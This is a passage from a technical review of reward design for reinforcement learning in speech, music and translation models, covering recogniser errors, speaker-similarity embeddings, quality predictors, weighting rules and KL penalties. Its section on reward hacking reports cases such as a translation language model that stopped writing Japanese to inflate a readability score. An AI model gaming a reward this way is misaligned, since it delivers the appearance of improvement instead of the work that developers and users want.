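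Ignoring every word that the recogniser misses in human speech would discard the words that most need checking, because words that are hard to recognise are also hard to synthesise. In synthetic speech, the other two recognisers found errors in 4% to 6% of those words, against 0.2% to 0.3% of the rest. In GRPO, mistakes that the recogniser makes on every reading cancel out. But if the recogniser gets "Phoebe" wrong however the voice says it, a correct reading and an incorrect one can score the same, and the reward then doesn't train the model to produce the correct one.

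### Errors that the recogniser hides

A recogniser can also transcribe a synthetic voice's mistake as if the voice had read the text correctly, because it uses the surrounding sentence to guess unclear words. *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News* (Luo and Wan, 2026) studied this with 110 news items in which the right reading of a number or name depends on context. In one item, the voice read the snooker score 13-11 as a range of numbers, roughly "thirteen through eleven", but the transcript still showed a score. In another, it called the Il-76 aircraft "Il minus seven six", but the transcript named the aircraft correctly.

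A reviewer judged the audio before looking at any transcript, and a second reviewer checked the results. The voice had made a mistake in 55 of the 110 items, and in 46 of these at least one recogniser wrote the correct form. That proportion is weak evidence about ordinary speech, because Luo and Wan picked items where they suspected hidden errors. Their next experiment gives better evidence of the cause. They cut the critical words out of the 46 recordings and transcribed them without the rest of the sentence, and 18 of the mistakes then appeared in the transcripts.

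The choice of recogniser made a large difference. Luo and Wan repeated the audit with a second speech system and collected 97 recordings with hidden mistakes from the two systems. Qwen3-ASR, which is built on a language model, wrote the correct form for 40 of them, while Paraformer did so for 2. Clark and colleagues use Qwen3-ASR in their reward, including for Chinese, while Wang and colleagues use Paraformer for Chinese. The same misreading could therefore lower a model's reward in one training run but not in the other.

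One remedy is to compare sounds instead of words. *SwanVoice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a recogniser that outputs phones (individual speech sounds) with their tones, and compares them with the sounds the text should produce. Many Chinese characters have more than one pronunciation, so a recogniser that outputs characters may give the right character even when the speech has the wrong pronunciation. The reward is exp(−WER), with phones in place of words. This approach requires a program that works out the correct sounds from the text, and the program would also have to recognise 13-11 as a score. Li and colleagues still name content accuracy as their model's main limitation.

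### Speaker similarity

To compare two voices, a network turns each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity between the two voice vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A low score corresponds to the complaint that a cloned voice sounds like somebody else or drifts away from the person it should imitate.

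The formula also affects this reward. Inworld adds 1 to the cosine and divides by 2, so an increase from 0.60 to 0.70 raises the reward by 0.05. Cai and colleagues divide the cosine by 0.85 and cap the result at 1, so the same increase raises the reward by 0.12, and any cosine above 0.85 gets the same reward. A cap makes sense if, as Yang and colleagues report, listeners notice little improvement once similarity passes a certain level. But the right cap depends on the network, because different networks score the same pair of recordings quite differently.

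Engineers train speaker-embedding networks to tell speakers apart, which takes only a few reliable clues. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk et al., 2025) examined seven such networks by trying to predict properties of a recording from its embedding. The embeddings predicted average pitch and voice quality well, but were much worse at predicting speaking rate, the length of sounds, and variation in pitch and loudness. A cloned voice with the right timbre but the wrong rhythm could therefore lose little or no reward.

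The networks also respond to features unrelated to a speaker's identity, such as the length of a recording and the noise in it. Carbonneau and colleagues split each speaker's recordings into two sets and measured how often a program confused them. An error rate of 50% means the program can't tell the sets apart, and a lower rate means the networks represent the same speaker differently in each set. Random splits gave about 50%. When one set held the short recordings and the other the long ones, the error rate fell to between 30% and 39%. When they added white noise with a hundredth of the speech's power to one set, it fell to between 15% and 38%.

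If the recording to be imitated is noisy, a model can probably raise its similarity score by copying the noise, while a predicted-quality term in the same reward pushes it to remove the noise. Such effects may also help explain why Clark and colleagues' clones scored higher for similarity than other recordings of the same people. On a scale from 0 to 100, the clones scored 81 for similarity to the recording they imitated, and the other recordings scored 74.

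Carbonneau and colleagues mention earlier work in which embeddings did agree with listeners' judgements, but Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, found hardly any agreement. They made 200 imitations of two Scottish and two Australian speakers, and had 47 listeners from the same regions compare each one with the person's own recording of the same sentence. Listeners rated the similarity of the speaker and of the accent separately. Similarity scores from two widely used networks correlated at −0.11 and 0.05 with the speaker ratings, and at −0.32 and −0.09 with the accent ratings. Listeners did hear differences between the imitations, and for one speaker they gave two systems average ratings above 3 and another system 1.14.

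Zhong and colleagues suspect that recording conditions and noise removal contributed to the mismatch, but they couldn't isolate these effects. Four voices are also too few to overturn the earlier findings. The evidence on accent is more consistent. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) also warns against using embedding distances to judge whether a clone has kept an accent. People care about whether the accent is kept when the voice is their own. In a study that Zhong and colleagues cite, speakers distinguished real recordings of themselves from clones 87% of the time, mainly by accent and prosody.

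### Predicted quality

A MOS predictor estimates the average rating listeners would give a speech sample. The reward uses this estimate as a proxy for complaints about hiss, buzzing, muffled sound and general artificiality. Inworld converts the 1-to-5 estimate to a 0-to-1 scale with (DNSMOS − 1)/4, so a half-point gain adds 0.125 to the reward.

The qualities a predictor responds to depend on the ratings it learned from. In *DNSMOS*, Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020) designed a predictor to evaluate noise suppressors, which remove background noise from speech. In *DNSMOS P.835*, Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2021) trained a later version on about 30,000 rated clips of noisy speech, most of them processed by about 40 suppressors. This version gives separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality, and Wang and colleagues use the overall score in their reward. Its training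 clips included many examples of noise and of the damage that suppressors do, but nothing that would obviously teach it to detect when a synthetic voice sounds bored.

When Reddy and colleagues averaged the overall scores for each suppressor, the correlation with human ratings was 0.98. For single clips it was 0.82, and for the speech score alone it was 0.71. GRPO compares single clips, so the lower figures are relevant, and even those come from the kind of audio the predictor was made for. Yang and colleagues point out that predictors do considerably worse on unfamiliar kinds of audio and usually don't indicate how uncertain their estimates are.

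UTMOS is closer to the task. It was developed for a 2022 competition to predict listeners' ratings (*UTMOS*, 2022) and did very well there. According to *SAMOS* (2024), the version most people now use is only one part of the winning system and lacks its phoneme encoder, which handled speech sounds. Predictors of this type score the audio without the text, so they can't check whether the voice said the right words.

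Automatic predictors of speech quality can also miss a loss of detail. Clark and colleagues compressed and rebuilt clean recordings with several codecs, then scored the results with a variant of UTMOS. The originals scored 3.69, copies from their own codec scored 3.70, and copies from a rival codec scored 3.72, even though the copies differed measurably from the originals in spectrum and speaker similarity. The same predictor gave only 2.80 to the human recordings in their multilingual benchmark.

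### Ten kinds of mistake

Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, tested which faults the predictors detect. They divided naturalness into ten dimensions and produced synthetic clips with a deliberate mistake in one dimension. For example, they changed the phonetic spelling to create a wrong sound ("seed" became "seeb"), added a comma to create a misplaced break ("I dropped my, keys"), and edited the finished audio to change the speed or add glitches. Three linguists marked every clip, and the final set of 860 clips contained equal numbers with and without each mistake.

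The table gives the correlation between three predictors' scores and the linguists' judgements. Zero means the score was unrelated to whether the clip contained the mistake, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Mistake | UTMOSv2 | NISQA | DNSMOS-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sound in a word | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stress on the wrong syllable | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Break in the wrong place | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
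| Emphasis on the wrong word | 0.20* | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Unsuitable intonation | 0.29* | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Unsuitable speed | 0.39* | 0.24* | 0.07 |
| Too little or too much expression | 0.10 | 0.35* | 0.41* |
| Emotion that doesn't fit the text | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Voice changes partway through | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Glitches and impossible sounds | 0.31* | 0.38* | 0.40* |

None of the predictors in the study, including a fourth called Audiobox-Aesthetics, detected wrong sounds, wrong syllable stress or misplaced breaks. All of them responded to glitches, though one of Audiobox-Aesthetics' four scores rose when a clip contained them. Its production-quality score also rose when one speaker's voice faded into another's. The main pattern was the same in the 516 clips where all three linguists agreed.

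The results for speed and expression may make the predictors look better than they are. Bamgbose and colleagues created the speed and expression mistakes by editing audio, which can leave traces, and they say it is unclear whether the predictors responded to the expression or to the traces. They created the clips with wrong sounds and misplaced breaks by changing the text before synthesis, which left no editing traces. Each dimension had only 46 to 128 clips, and the mistakes speech models make on their own may be subtler.

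Even so, the study reveals a gap in detecting stress errors that adding the other two measures might not fill. One of its test words was "harvest" with the stress on the second syllable. A recogniser may well still transcribe this as "harvest", and a speaker embedding captures mainly timbre and pitch range. A reward combining all three measures could easily give the reading the maximum score, even though the linguists agreed more closely on stress errors than on any other kind.

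The study also tested four audio language models, which accept recordings along with written instructions. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was given the text and simply asked to rate naturalness, its ratings correlated at 0.41 with wrong sounds and 0.31 with wrong stress. A description of all ten dimensions helped it find these mistakes even without the text. But no model was consistently reliable, and when asked for ten separate scores, two of the four gave nearly every clip the top mark on nearly every dimension.

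## Combining several measures into one reward

A developer who measures recognition, speaker similarity and predicted quality has to merge the three scores into one before GRPO can use them. The merging rule determines how much of one score the model can give up to raise another. The published weights describe only part of that rule and can be misleading on their own.

### Rules for combining measures

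Most speech rewards are weighted sums. In a sum, a large enough gain in one measure makes up for any loss in another, and the gain needed depends on the formulas as well as the weights. With the equal weights and formulas of the *TTS-1 Technical Report*, getting one word in ten wrong lowers a reading's score by 0.22 points, which a rise of 0.44 in cosine similarity or 0.88 in DNSMOS would offset. SwanVoice, by Li and colleagues, also uses equal weights, averaging exp(−error rate) and the plain cosine. In SwanVoice, a rise of 0.095 in the cosine makes up for an error rate of 10%. Relative to recognition, similarity therefore counts more than four times as much in SwanVoice as in TTS-1, although both use equal weights.

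A harmonic mean gives more influence to the weakest part. For two scores a and b, it is

2ab / (a + b)

A reading with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has the same ordinary average as one with 0.7 and 0.7, but its harmonic mean is 0.64 instead of 0.70. If either score is zero, the harmonic mean is zero. This suits a developer who wants no serious weakness in any measured quality, but the scores must have comparable scales. A cosine similarity of 0.7 may be excellent for one speaker network, while a recognition score of 0.9 means that one word in ten is wrong, yet similarity would still count as the weaker score. Training on the harmonic mean can also produce monotone speech if neither score measures pitch.

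Another approach scores each prompt on only one measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator this way in *PromptRL*, tagging each prompt with one of three rewards. All the images in a group then have the same kind of score, so the measures don't need a common scale. For speech, Wang and colleagues tested two ways to combine measures in FlowTTS-GRPO. In one, they picked a measure at random for each prompt, with probabilities in place of weights. When the measure is voice similarity, a reading in the right voice can get the highest score even if it garbles half the words. The model learns to balance the measures only over many prompts, as updates for one measure partly undo updates for another.

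A developer can also apply a measure only to the prompts where it is relevant. Inworld's framework allows a speaking-style reward for texts with a tag such as "whispering", and a reward for sighs or breaths where the text specifies them. A whisper may sound less like the speaker's normal voice, so the model has to trade style against similarity on those prompts, but the style reward does not encourage whispering elsewhere. Inworld's reported reward experiments used only the three measures that apply to every prompt.

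### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose a model reads a sentence four times. Recognition is 1 − WER, and the scaled columns show each score minus the average for that measure across the four readings, divided by the measure's spread.

| Reading | Recognition | Similarity | Sum | Harmonic mean | Scaled recognition | Scaled similarity | Scaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 0.747 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |
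| B | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.67 | 0.813 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 0.869 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.83 | 0.915 | −1.34 | 1.34 | 0 |

The plain sum is highest for D, which has the most wrong words. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Similarity alone would have given the same values, so recognition has no effect despite carrying half the nominal weight. From each reading to the next, similarity rises by 0.10 while recognition falls by only 0.02, so recognition would need more than five times the weight of similarity to put A first. Weighting recognition at 0.7 and similarity at 0.3 would still leave D in front. The harmonic mean is also highest for D, because similarity is the lower score in every reading.

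Dividing each measure by its spread (0.022 for recognition and 0.112 for similarity) makes the steps in the two measures equal. With equal weights, the four readings then tie, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Inworld's formulas produce nearly the same tie without calculating any spread. If DNSMOS is the same for all four readings, recognition and similarity add up to 1.775 for A and 1.789 for D.

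The tie also breaks if the developer raises the weight of recognition by 1%, which puts A first by a tiny margin. If GRPO then divides the total by its own spread, that margin grows to the full advantage of 1.34, as if similarity had no weight.

None of these results shows which reading listeners would prefer. Dividing each measure by its spread gives a typical difference in recognition the same weight as a typical difference in similarity, but what is typical depends on how much the generator's readings vary. As training makes wrong words rarer, the spread in recognition usually shrinks, so each remaining error lowers the reward more, even though listeners may mind an error as much as before.

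### Scaling the measures

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much influence each part of an unscaled sum has on the advantage. For uncorrelated measures and large groups, the correlation between a measure and the advantage is

(spread of the measure) / (spread of the total)

If a reward adds two uncorrelated measures with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The total then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first measure and 0.98 with the second, so training mostly raises the second.

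An experiment on translation from English to Japanese used a reward that added an accuracy score to a readability score, which varied more. One language model trained with this reward learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one passage it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Scaling each measure within the group before adding them prevented this. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred translations from models trained with the scaled reward to those of the original model in 69% of cases, compared with 36% for the unscaled reward.

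*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also scales each measure separately, but for a different reason. Suppose a group contains two outputs, and each can pass or fail two tests. Ordinary GRPO divides the total score by its spread within the group, so the better output gets the same advantage whether it passes one more test than the other or two more. Scaling each test separately gives the better output twice as much advantage for passing two more tests as for passing one more.

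Developers must also choose which outputs to include when they calculate the spread. *M5-TTS* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread among readings of a single prompt to scale speaker similarity and a score for pause length, then adds them with weights of 1.0 and 0.5. With this method, a measure that hardly varies on some prompt, perhaps only through measurement noise, can get as much influence there as one with large differences. FlowTTS-GRPO uses the spread over the whole training batch, which avoids this problem but includes differences between prompts. If some voices are harder to imitate than others, similarity will have a large batch spread. GRPO cancels those differences when it compares readings of the same prompt, so similarity would end up with less influence than its weight suggests.

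M5-TTS handles recognition errors separately from the summed reward. Its training code counts the errors at each character of the text, compares them across the group, and applies the result to the audio where that character occurs. Errors also lower the advantage of the audio just before them, since an earlier choice may have caused the mistake. A reading with the right voice and one wrong word can then get credit for the voice throughout and a penalty mainly around that word.

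### Scaled sums against random assignment

Wang and colleagues compared several of these rules while training CosyVoice 3.0, a speech model with two stages. The first predicts tokens from the text, and the second turns them into detailed sound. The team trained only the second stage, using similarity, recognition and DNSMOS as measures. With an unscaled sum, DNSMOS rose quickly and similarity slowly, as one would expect, since DNSMOS scores varied more. Random assignment also raised the measures, but they fluctuated early in training. Dividing each measure by its spread within the batch before summing raised them faster and more steadily, so the team chose that rule.

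After scaling, the weights had the intended effect. With a DNSMOS weight of 0.2, against 1.0 for each of the other two measures, DNSMOS stayed near its starting value. Raising the weight to 1.0 made DNSMOS rise faster and similarity rise more slowly. Wang and colleagues still had to choose a weight, and they settled on 0.4 because they considered similarity critical for voice cloning.

On Chinese test sentences, the final reward raised similarity from 0.830 to 0.859 when measured by the network used in training, and from 0.777 to 0.804 when measured by a different one. DNSMOS rose from 3.35 to 3.54. The character error rate worsened slightly, from 1.20% to 1.26%, probably because the untrained first stage mostly determines the words. For F5-TTS, which produces sound directly from text, training lowered the character error rate from 1.81% to 1.55%.

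They then ran a listening test in Chinese and English, with 30 samples and ten native speakers for each language. Listeners preferred the trained versions of both models to the originals, overall and for similarity of timbre. This is good evidence that the scaled reward improved these voices, but not that scaling beats random assignment, because the listeners heard no models trained with the other rules. The choice of scaling rests on how fast the rewarded measures rose, and a faster rise helps only if those measures match what listeners hear.

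### Overlapping measures

Scaling does not stop a reward from double-counting what its measures have in common. Suppose a reward adds two MOS predictors and a recognition score, all scaled and equally weighted. If the predictors correlate at 0.8 with each other and not at all with recognition, they account for 78% of the variance in the total, more than their two-thirds share of the weight.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tested a correction that separates the measures into uncorrelated parts before adding them. The correction can backfire badly. With two measures of weights a and b, it gives the lighter one a negative weight once their correlation exceeds

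2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. When they trained a language model on mathematics with nearly identical rewards for accuracy and format, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In other experiments, with three or four rewards for using software tools, the correction raised the training reward but not accuracy on new tasks. They note that overlap needs no correction if the developer means the weights to apply to the original scores. A speech developer may want quality to count for more, but should know that adding a second MOS predictor has that effect.

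### Conditions instead of weights

Changing the weights may have little effect if one goal is much easier to reach than another. Liu and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model soon learned to keep its answers short, and its accuracy fell early in training. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a difficult competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

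Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Accuracy on the competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A speech developer could similarly reward predicted quality only in readings with every word right. Clean sound could then never make up for a wrong word, but the quality measure would have no effect in a group where every reading has an error.

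Pass marks can also reduce conflict between measures. *FlexiVoice* (2026) describes a speech model that learns to express emotions in a given person's voice. The more emotional a reading is, the less it resembles the calm recording of that person, so a graded similarity score conflicts with the emotion reward. Models trained with that score improved little or got worse on the tests. Replacing it with a yes-or-no check for the same speaker brought significant improvements. As long as a reading passes the check, it can differ more from the recording without losing reward.

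### The combined reward in TTS-1

Inworld tested a simple equal-weight sum of three measures. It started from the SFT version of TTS-1 and trained three models, each on a different measure, and a fourth on the sum. Training used a 1,000-hour subset of the company's English fine-tuning data, with eight readings per prompt. Each single-measure model improved on its own measure, and the combined model improved on all three. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* concludes that the combined model had better overall quality than the specialised ones, but its evidence is a set of training curves for the same three measures.

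Average English WER fell from 7.9% to 6.3%, with drops for short texts (11.3% to 9.6%), medium ones (4.0% to 2.3%) and long ones (8.5% to 7.0%). For the larger model, TTS-1-Max, the average fell from 6.9% to 5.1%. These figures, all produced by a speech recogniser, show that training on the sum didn't raise the other two measures at the expense of accuracy.

People judged other aspects of the system, voting on versions that Inworld had trained to follow tags for style and non-verbal sounds. In the blind vote on the finished models, TTS-1 won 56% to 63% of its comparisons with each commercial rival, based on 38 to 50 votes per pairing. The software chose a built-in voice at random for each system, so taste in voices may have affected the result. Because the vote left out the SFT-only versions, the wins could also have come from earlier training, which included a million hours of audio, rather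 than from the reward.

### Does combining measures prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the reward without making the improvement it was meant to measure. Developers often combine measures to prevent this, reasoning that a trick that inflates one measure will lower another. In *FlowSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) saw signs of reward hacking when they trained a speech enhancer, a model that removes noise from recordings. Training on DNSMOS alone raised that score to a level they found implausible, while training on speaker similarity or a measure of content alone lowered DNSMOS. Training on a scaled sum of the three raised them all, but the weights needed careful tuning.

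They concluded that combining the measures reduces reward hacking, but the evidence is partly circular. When the reward used only one measure, the other two scores served as outside checks and revealed the damage. Once all three are in the reward, no outside check remains, so higher scores on all three show only that the model can raise them together.

*SCORE* (2025) provides a better check, though it selects among finished audio clips instead of training a generator. Selecting by predicted production quality alone raised a standard measure of how well the sound matched the text description. But a separate measure of the same thing, not used in the selection, was lower than with no selection. A reward that combined several standardised scores did better, but none of these results came from listeners.

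Adding a measure can also create problems. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* describes an attempt to fix monotone speech by adding speaker similarity to a reward based on speech recognition. Similarity rose, but the character error rate became much worse, and the model often kept generating after finishing the text. In *FlowGRPO for Vocal Separation* (Zuo, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to extract singing from music. Using a scaled sum of three measures as the reward gave worse results on all five evaluation metrics than using one of the measures alone. The sum did better on four of the five after faulty recordings were removed from the training data, but the study didn't test the single measure with the cleaned data. No listeners judged the results, and most of the differences were small.

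Adding a second measure to a sum stops a trick only if the trick lowers that measure by more than it raises the others. In the translation experiment, the accuracy score fell when the model switched to English, but the readability score rose by more. If a trick raises every measure, as can happen with several MOS predictors, adding them together gives no protection.

Berdoz and colleagues put the claim to listeners. They trained five versions of UniSE, a speech enhancer, that differed only in the reward: none, DNSMOS alone, UTMOS alone, 1 − WER alone, and the plain sum of all three. In each of their ten comparisons, the 21 raters heard a noisy recording and two cleaned versions, and had to choose one. The paper's results table and its text don't quite agree on how often each trained version beat the one with no reinforcement learning:

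| Reward | Elo rating | Wins against no reinforcement learning (table) | Same (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1571 | 71.4% | 71% |
| WER alone | 1541 | 40.0% | 40% |
| UTMOS alone | 1494 | 51.7% | 55% |
| No reinforcement learning | 1476 | – | – |
| DNSMOS alone | 1335 | 33.3% | 37% |

The discrepancies for UTMOS and DNSMOS don't change which side won, but they show that a difference of a few points is weak evidence. The number of votes is a bigger problem. The 210 comparisons covered ten pairings, which would be 21 votes each if the software had spread them evenly, but the percentages suggest that it did not. The 52.5% win rate between the combined reward and WER alone requires at least 40 votes, and two other pairings require at least 41 and 29. That leaves at most 100 votes for the other seven, an average of about 14. With 14 votes, the 71.4% for the combined reward would be 10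 wins, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time if listeners had no preference.

The clearest result is that training on DNSMOS alone made the model worse. That model lost every comparison with the models trained on the combined reward and on UTMOS, and its rating is 141 points below that of the model with no reinforcement learning. Adding the other two measures apparently prevented this harm, which supports combining measures when one of them is easy to exploit.

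The evidence for combining measures in general is much weaker. The combined reward is rated 30 points above WER alone, which implies winning 54% of comparisons, and it won 52.5% of the direct ones. Berdoz and colleagues say that their test confirms a preference for the combined reward over every single measure, but the votes are also consistent with no difference between the combined reward and WER alone. The rating for WER is also uncertain. It is 65 points above the rating for the model with no reinforcement learning, which implies that the WER version would win 59% of comparisons between the two, but it won only 40% of the direct ones.

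The experiment also had no version trained on WER and UTMOS without DNSMOS. Listeners might have liked that version as much as the one trained on the full sum, or more, since DNSMOS did the most damage when used alone.

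## How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are combined

Developers apply these rewards to models that have already learned to generate speech, images or music by imitating examples. This earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), determines which outputs the model produces at first, and so which ones the reward can reinforce. SFT is also the source of every quality the reward doesn't measure, and reinforcement learning can damage those qualities unless something keeps the model close to what it learned earlier.

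### What imitation supplies

An untrained version of TTS-1 would pick its audio tokens more or less at random, so eight readings of a sentence would all be noise. A speech recogniser would get every word wrong in all of them. Any differences in score would be due to chance, and GRPO would reinforce whichever noise happened to score higher. After supervised fine-tuning, all eight readings are speech, and the score can distinguish a reading that skips a word from those that don't.

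SFT also provides a much more detailed training signal, because the model learns from every token of a recording, while a reward is a single number for a whole reading. Those tokens capture the speaker's breaths, pauses and changes of pitch, so engineers don't have to list them.

Reinforcement learning can weaken these qualities even when the reward has no term for them. If the reward comes from a speech recogniser that transcribes flat readings slightly more accurately than lively ones, training would gradually flatten the voice. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) criticises earlier systems that used imitation only to start reinforcement learning and then let the reward overwrite what the model had learned. This can do harm when the reward leaves out part of the task, as hand-written rewards usually do.

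One precaution is to leave out prompts that ask for something the reward doesn't measure. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, describe a commercial speech model whose basic reward covers correct content, length, variety and the timing of pauses. The first phase of reinforcement learning leaves out prompts that ask for a speaking style, a sound such as laughter, or a dialect, because the reward doesn't measure whether the model complied. A later phase brings back the dialect prompts and adds a classifier that checks the dialect.

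### Three formulas that preserve earlier learning

The most common tie is the KL penalty. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the reference is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over outputs that the policy now produces, of

ln(policy's probability / reference's probability)

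The *TTS-1 Technical Report* gives preventing degenerate outputs as the reason for the penalty. In practice, the code estimates it for each token. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) uses x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. A token adds nothing if its probability hasn't changed, 0.64 if it has risen from 0.10 to 0.40, and 0.31 if it has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05.

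The KL penalty is averaged over the current policy's outputs, so it is large for new behaviour and small for lost behaviour. Suppose half of the reference model's readings are lively and half are flat. A policy that stops producing lively readings has a KL of only ln 2, or 0.69, for a whole reading. A policy that switches to a kind of reading the reference produces one time in a million has a KL of 13.8. The penalty therefore helps prevent bizarre noises but does little to prevent monotony, as long as the training recordings include plenty of monotonous speech.

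Another option is to keep the original training loss in the objective:

average reward − λ × training loss

Here λ is the weight of the loss, and the loss rises when the model makes real recordings less probable. If half of the recordings are lively but only one in a thousand of the policy's readings is, the loss per recording rises by about 2.8, while the KL for the same change is about 0.7. The loss penalises lost behaviour more heavily than the KL does because the recordings still contain that behaviour.

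Developers can also put the probability from the earlier model directly into the reward. For a melody generator that chooses one note at a time, Jaques and colleagues used

reward = ln p(note | notes so far) + rule reward / c

where p comes from the frozen model trained on data, and a smaller c gives the rules more influence. This includes only part of the KL penalty, which also favours variety. Suppose the data model gives one note a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the rules are indifferent between them. With the log probability alone, the best policy always plays the likelier note. With the full KL penalty, the best policy keeps the 60–40 split.

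### Sequence Tutor

Jaques and colleagues developed their method, also called RL Tuner, at Google's Magenta project. They extracted single-line melodies from 30,000 songs and trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note. The melodies this network generated had no structure, and 63% of their notes were part of a run that repeated one note excessively.

Magenta's *tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016) then used a reward based on a textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint. Under its rules, the melody should stay in key, start on the key's main note (the tonic), and not repeat a note more than four times in a row without a rest or a held note. After a large leap, it should move back in the opposite direction. Its highest and lowest notes should each occur only once. The model also earned reward for playing motifs, defined as bars with at least three different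 notes, and for repeating them.

The sizes of the rewards mattered a lot. The penalty for excessive repetition was 100 points, which became 200 after division by c = 0.5. A note that the data model gives a 1% probability has a log probability of −4.6, a much smaller penalty, so almost any other note was better than another repetition. A melody with a unique highest or lowest note earned only 3 points, and only at its end. Training also halved the value of a reward for each step of delay, so 3 points ten steps ahead added almost nothing to the total.

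The team trained three versions. The Q version used the log-probability formula, while the Ψ and G versions used a full KL penalty in two different algorithms. These are some of the results for 100,000 melodies from each model:

| Property | Data only | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
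| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The heavily penalised repetitions disappeared, but unique highest notes became rarer, even though they were rewarded. Off-key notes also increased, slightly in the Q and Ψ versions and drastically in the G version. Yet the G version had the highest average log probability under the data model. Jaques and colleagues noticed that it still played runs of repeated notes, to which the data model assigned high probability. A high average can therefore result from reproducing the data model's worst flaw.

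For comparison, they also trained a model on the rules alone. The data model gave the rules-only model's notes an average log probability of −3.65, about what it would give to notes picked at random from the 38 options. The three tied versions all stayed closer to the data.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared 192 pairs of melodies, and each of the four models in the table appeared in about half of the pairs. They preferred all three trained versions to the data-only model, and they preferred Q and Ψ to G. The first result is unsurprising, since the data-only model kept repeating itself. The listeners never heard the model trained on rules alone, so the study supports adding rules to data but doesn't show that people prefer the combination to rules alone.

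### Conflicting rules and predicted enjoyment

Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *RL-Duet*, object that nobody can write a complete list of rules for good music, and that the rules on any list can conflict. For example, a rule that penalizes flat melodies may reward random jumps, while another rule encourages repetition. The right balance between rules also depends on the style and the passage, but a weighted sum of rule scores uses the same weights throughout.

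They tried some of Sequence Tutor's rules, with the original weights, on a model that improvises an accompaniment to a human part. The resulting music had awkward rhythms and large leaps. This was a hard test because the rules did not take the human part into account, and Jaques and colleagues had tuned the weights for a different task. Still, it shows that hand-tuned weights may not work well on a new task.

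Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded notes that networks trained on Bach chorales rated as likely. Some of these networks took both the machine's part and the human's as input, one took only the machine's, and one took only the human's. The researchers kept only the penalty for excessive repetition from Sequence Tutor's list. In a test with 125 listeners and 2,000 votes, this model won 58% of comparisons with one trained by imitation alone. They left the rule-based model out of the test because some of its music was obviously bad, so the vote doesn't measure how much replacing the rules improved the music for listeners.

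*SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) used a predictor of enjoyment instead of Bach's chorales, which don't show what today's listeners like. Its model composes piano music as notes, which a program turned into ten seconds of sound. Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, trained on people's ratings, then predicted how much listeners would enjoy it. GRPO, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04, raised this score. After 200 training steps, the music had more notes, fewer pauses and a greater range of loudness.

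Fourteen listeners from a computer science department each rated excerpts from both models on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 4.1, and the tuned model scored 1.2 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.8. The gain is encouraging given that tuning took only 50 minutes on one graphics card. As with Sequence Tutor, though, some of the improvement probably came from fixing an obvious fault, since the original model sometimes left long gaps. The tuned model's music also often received higher predicted scores than recordings by famous pianists, which Jonason and colleagues attribute to the limits of the predictor rather than the quality of the music.

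### The training loss in a speech reward

Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tested a tie based on the training loss. They worked with WaveGrad 2R, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until speech remains. Such a model learns by predicting the noise in a noisy signal, and its prediction error is the diffusion loss. Their method, DLPO, subtracts this loss from the reward:

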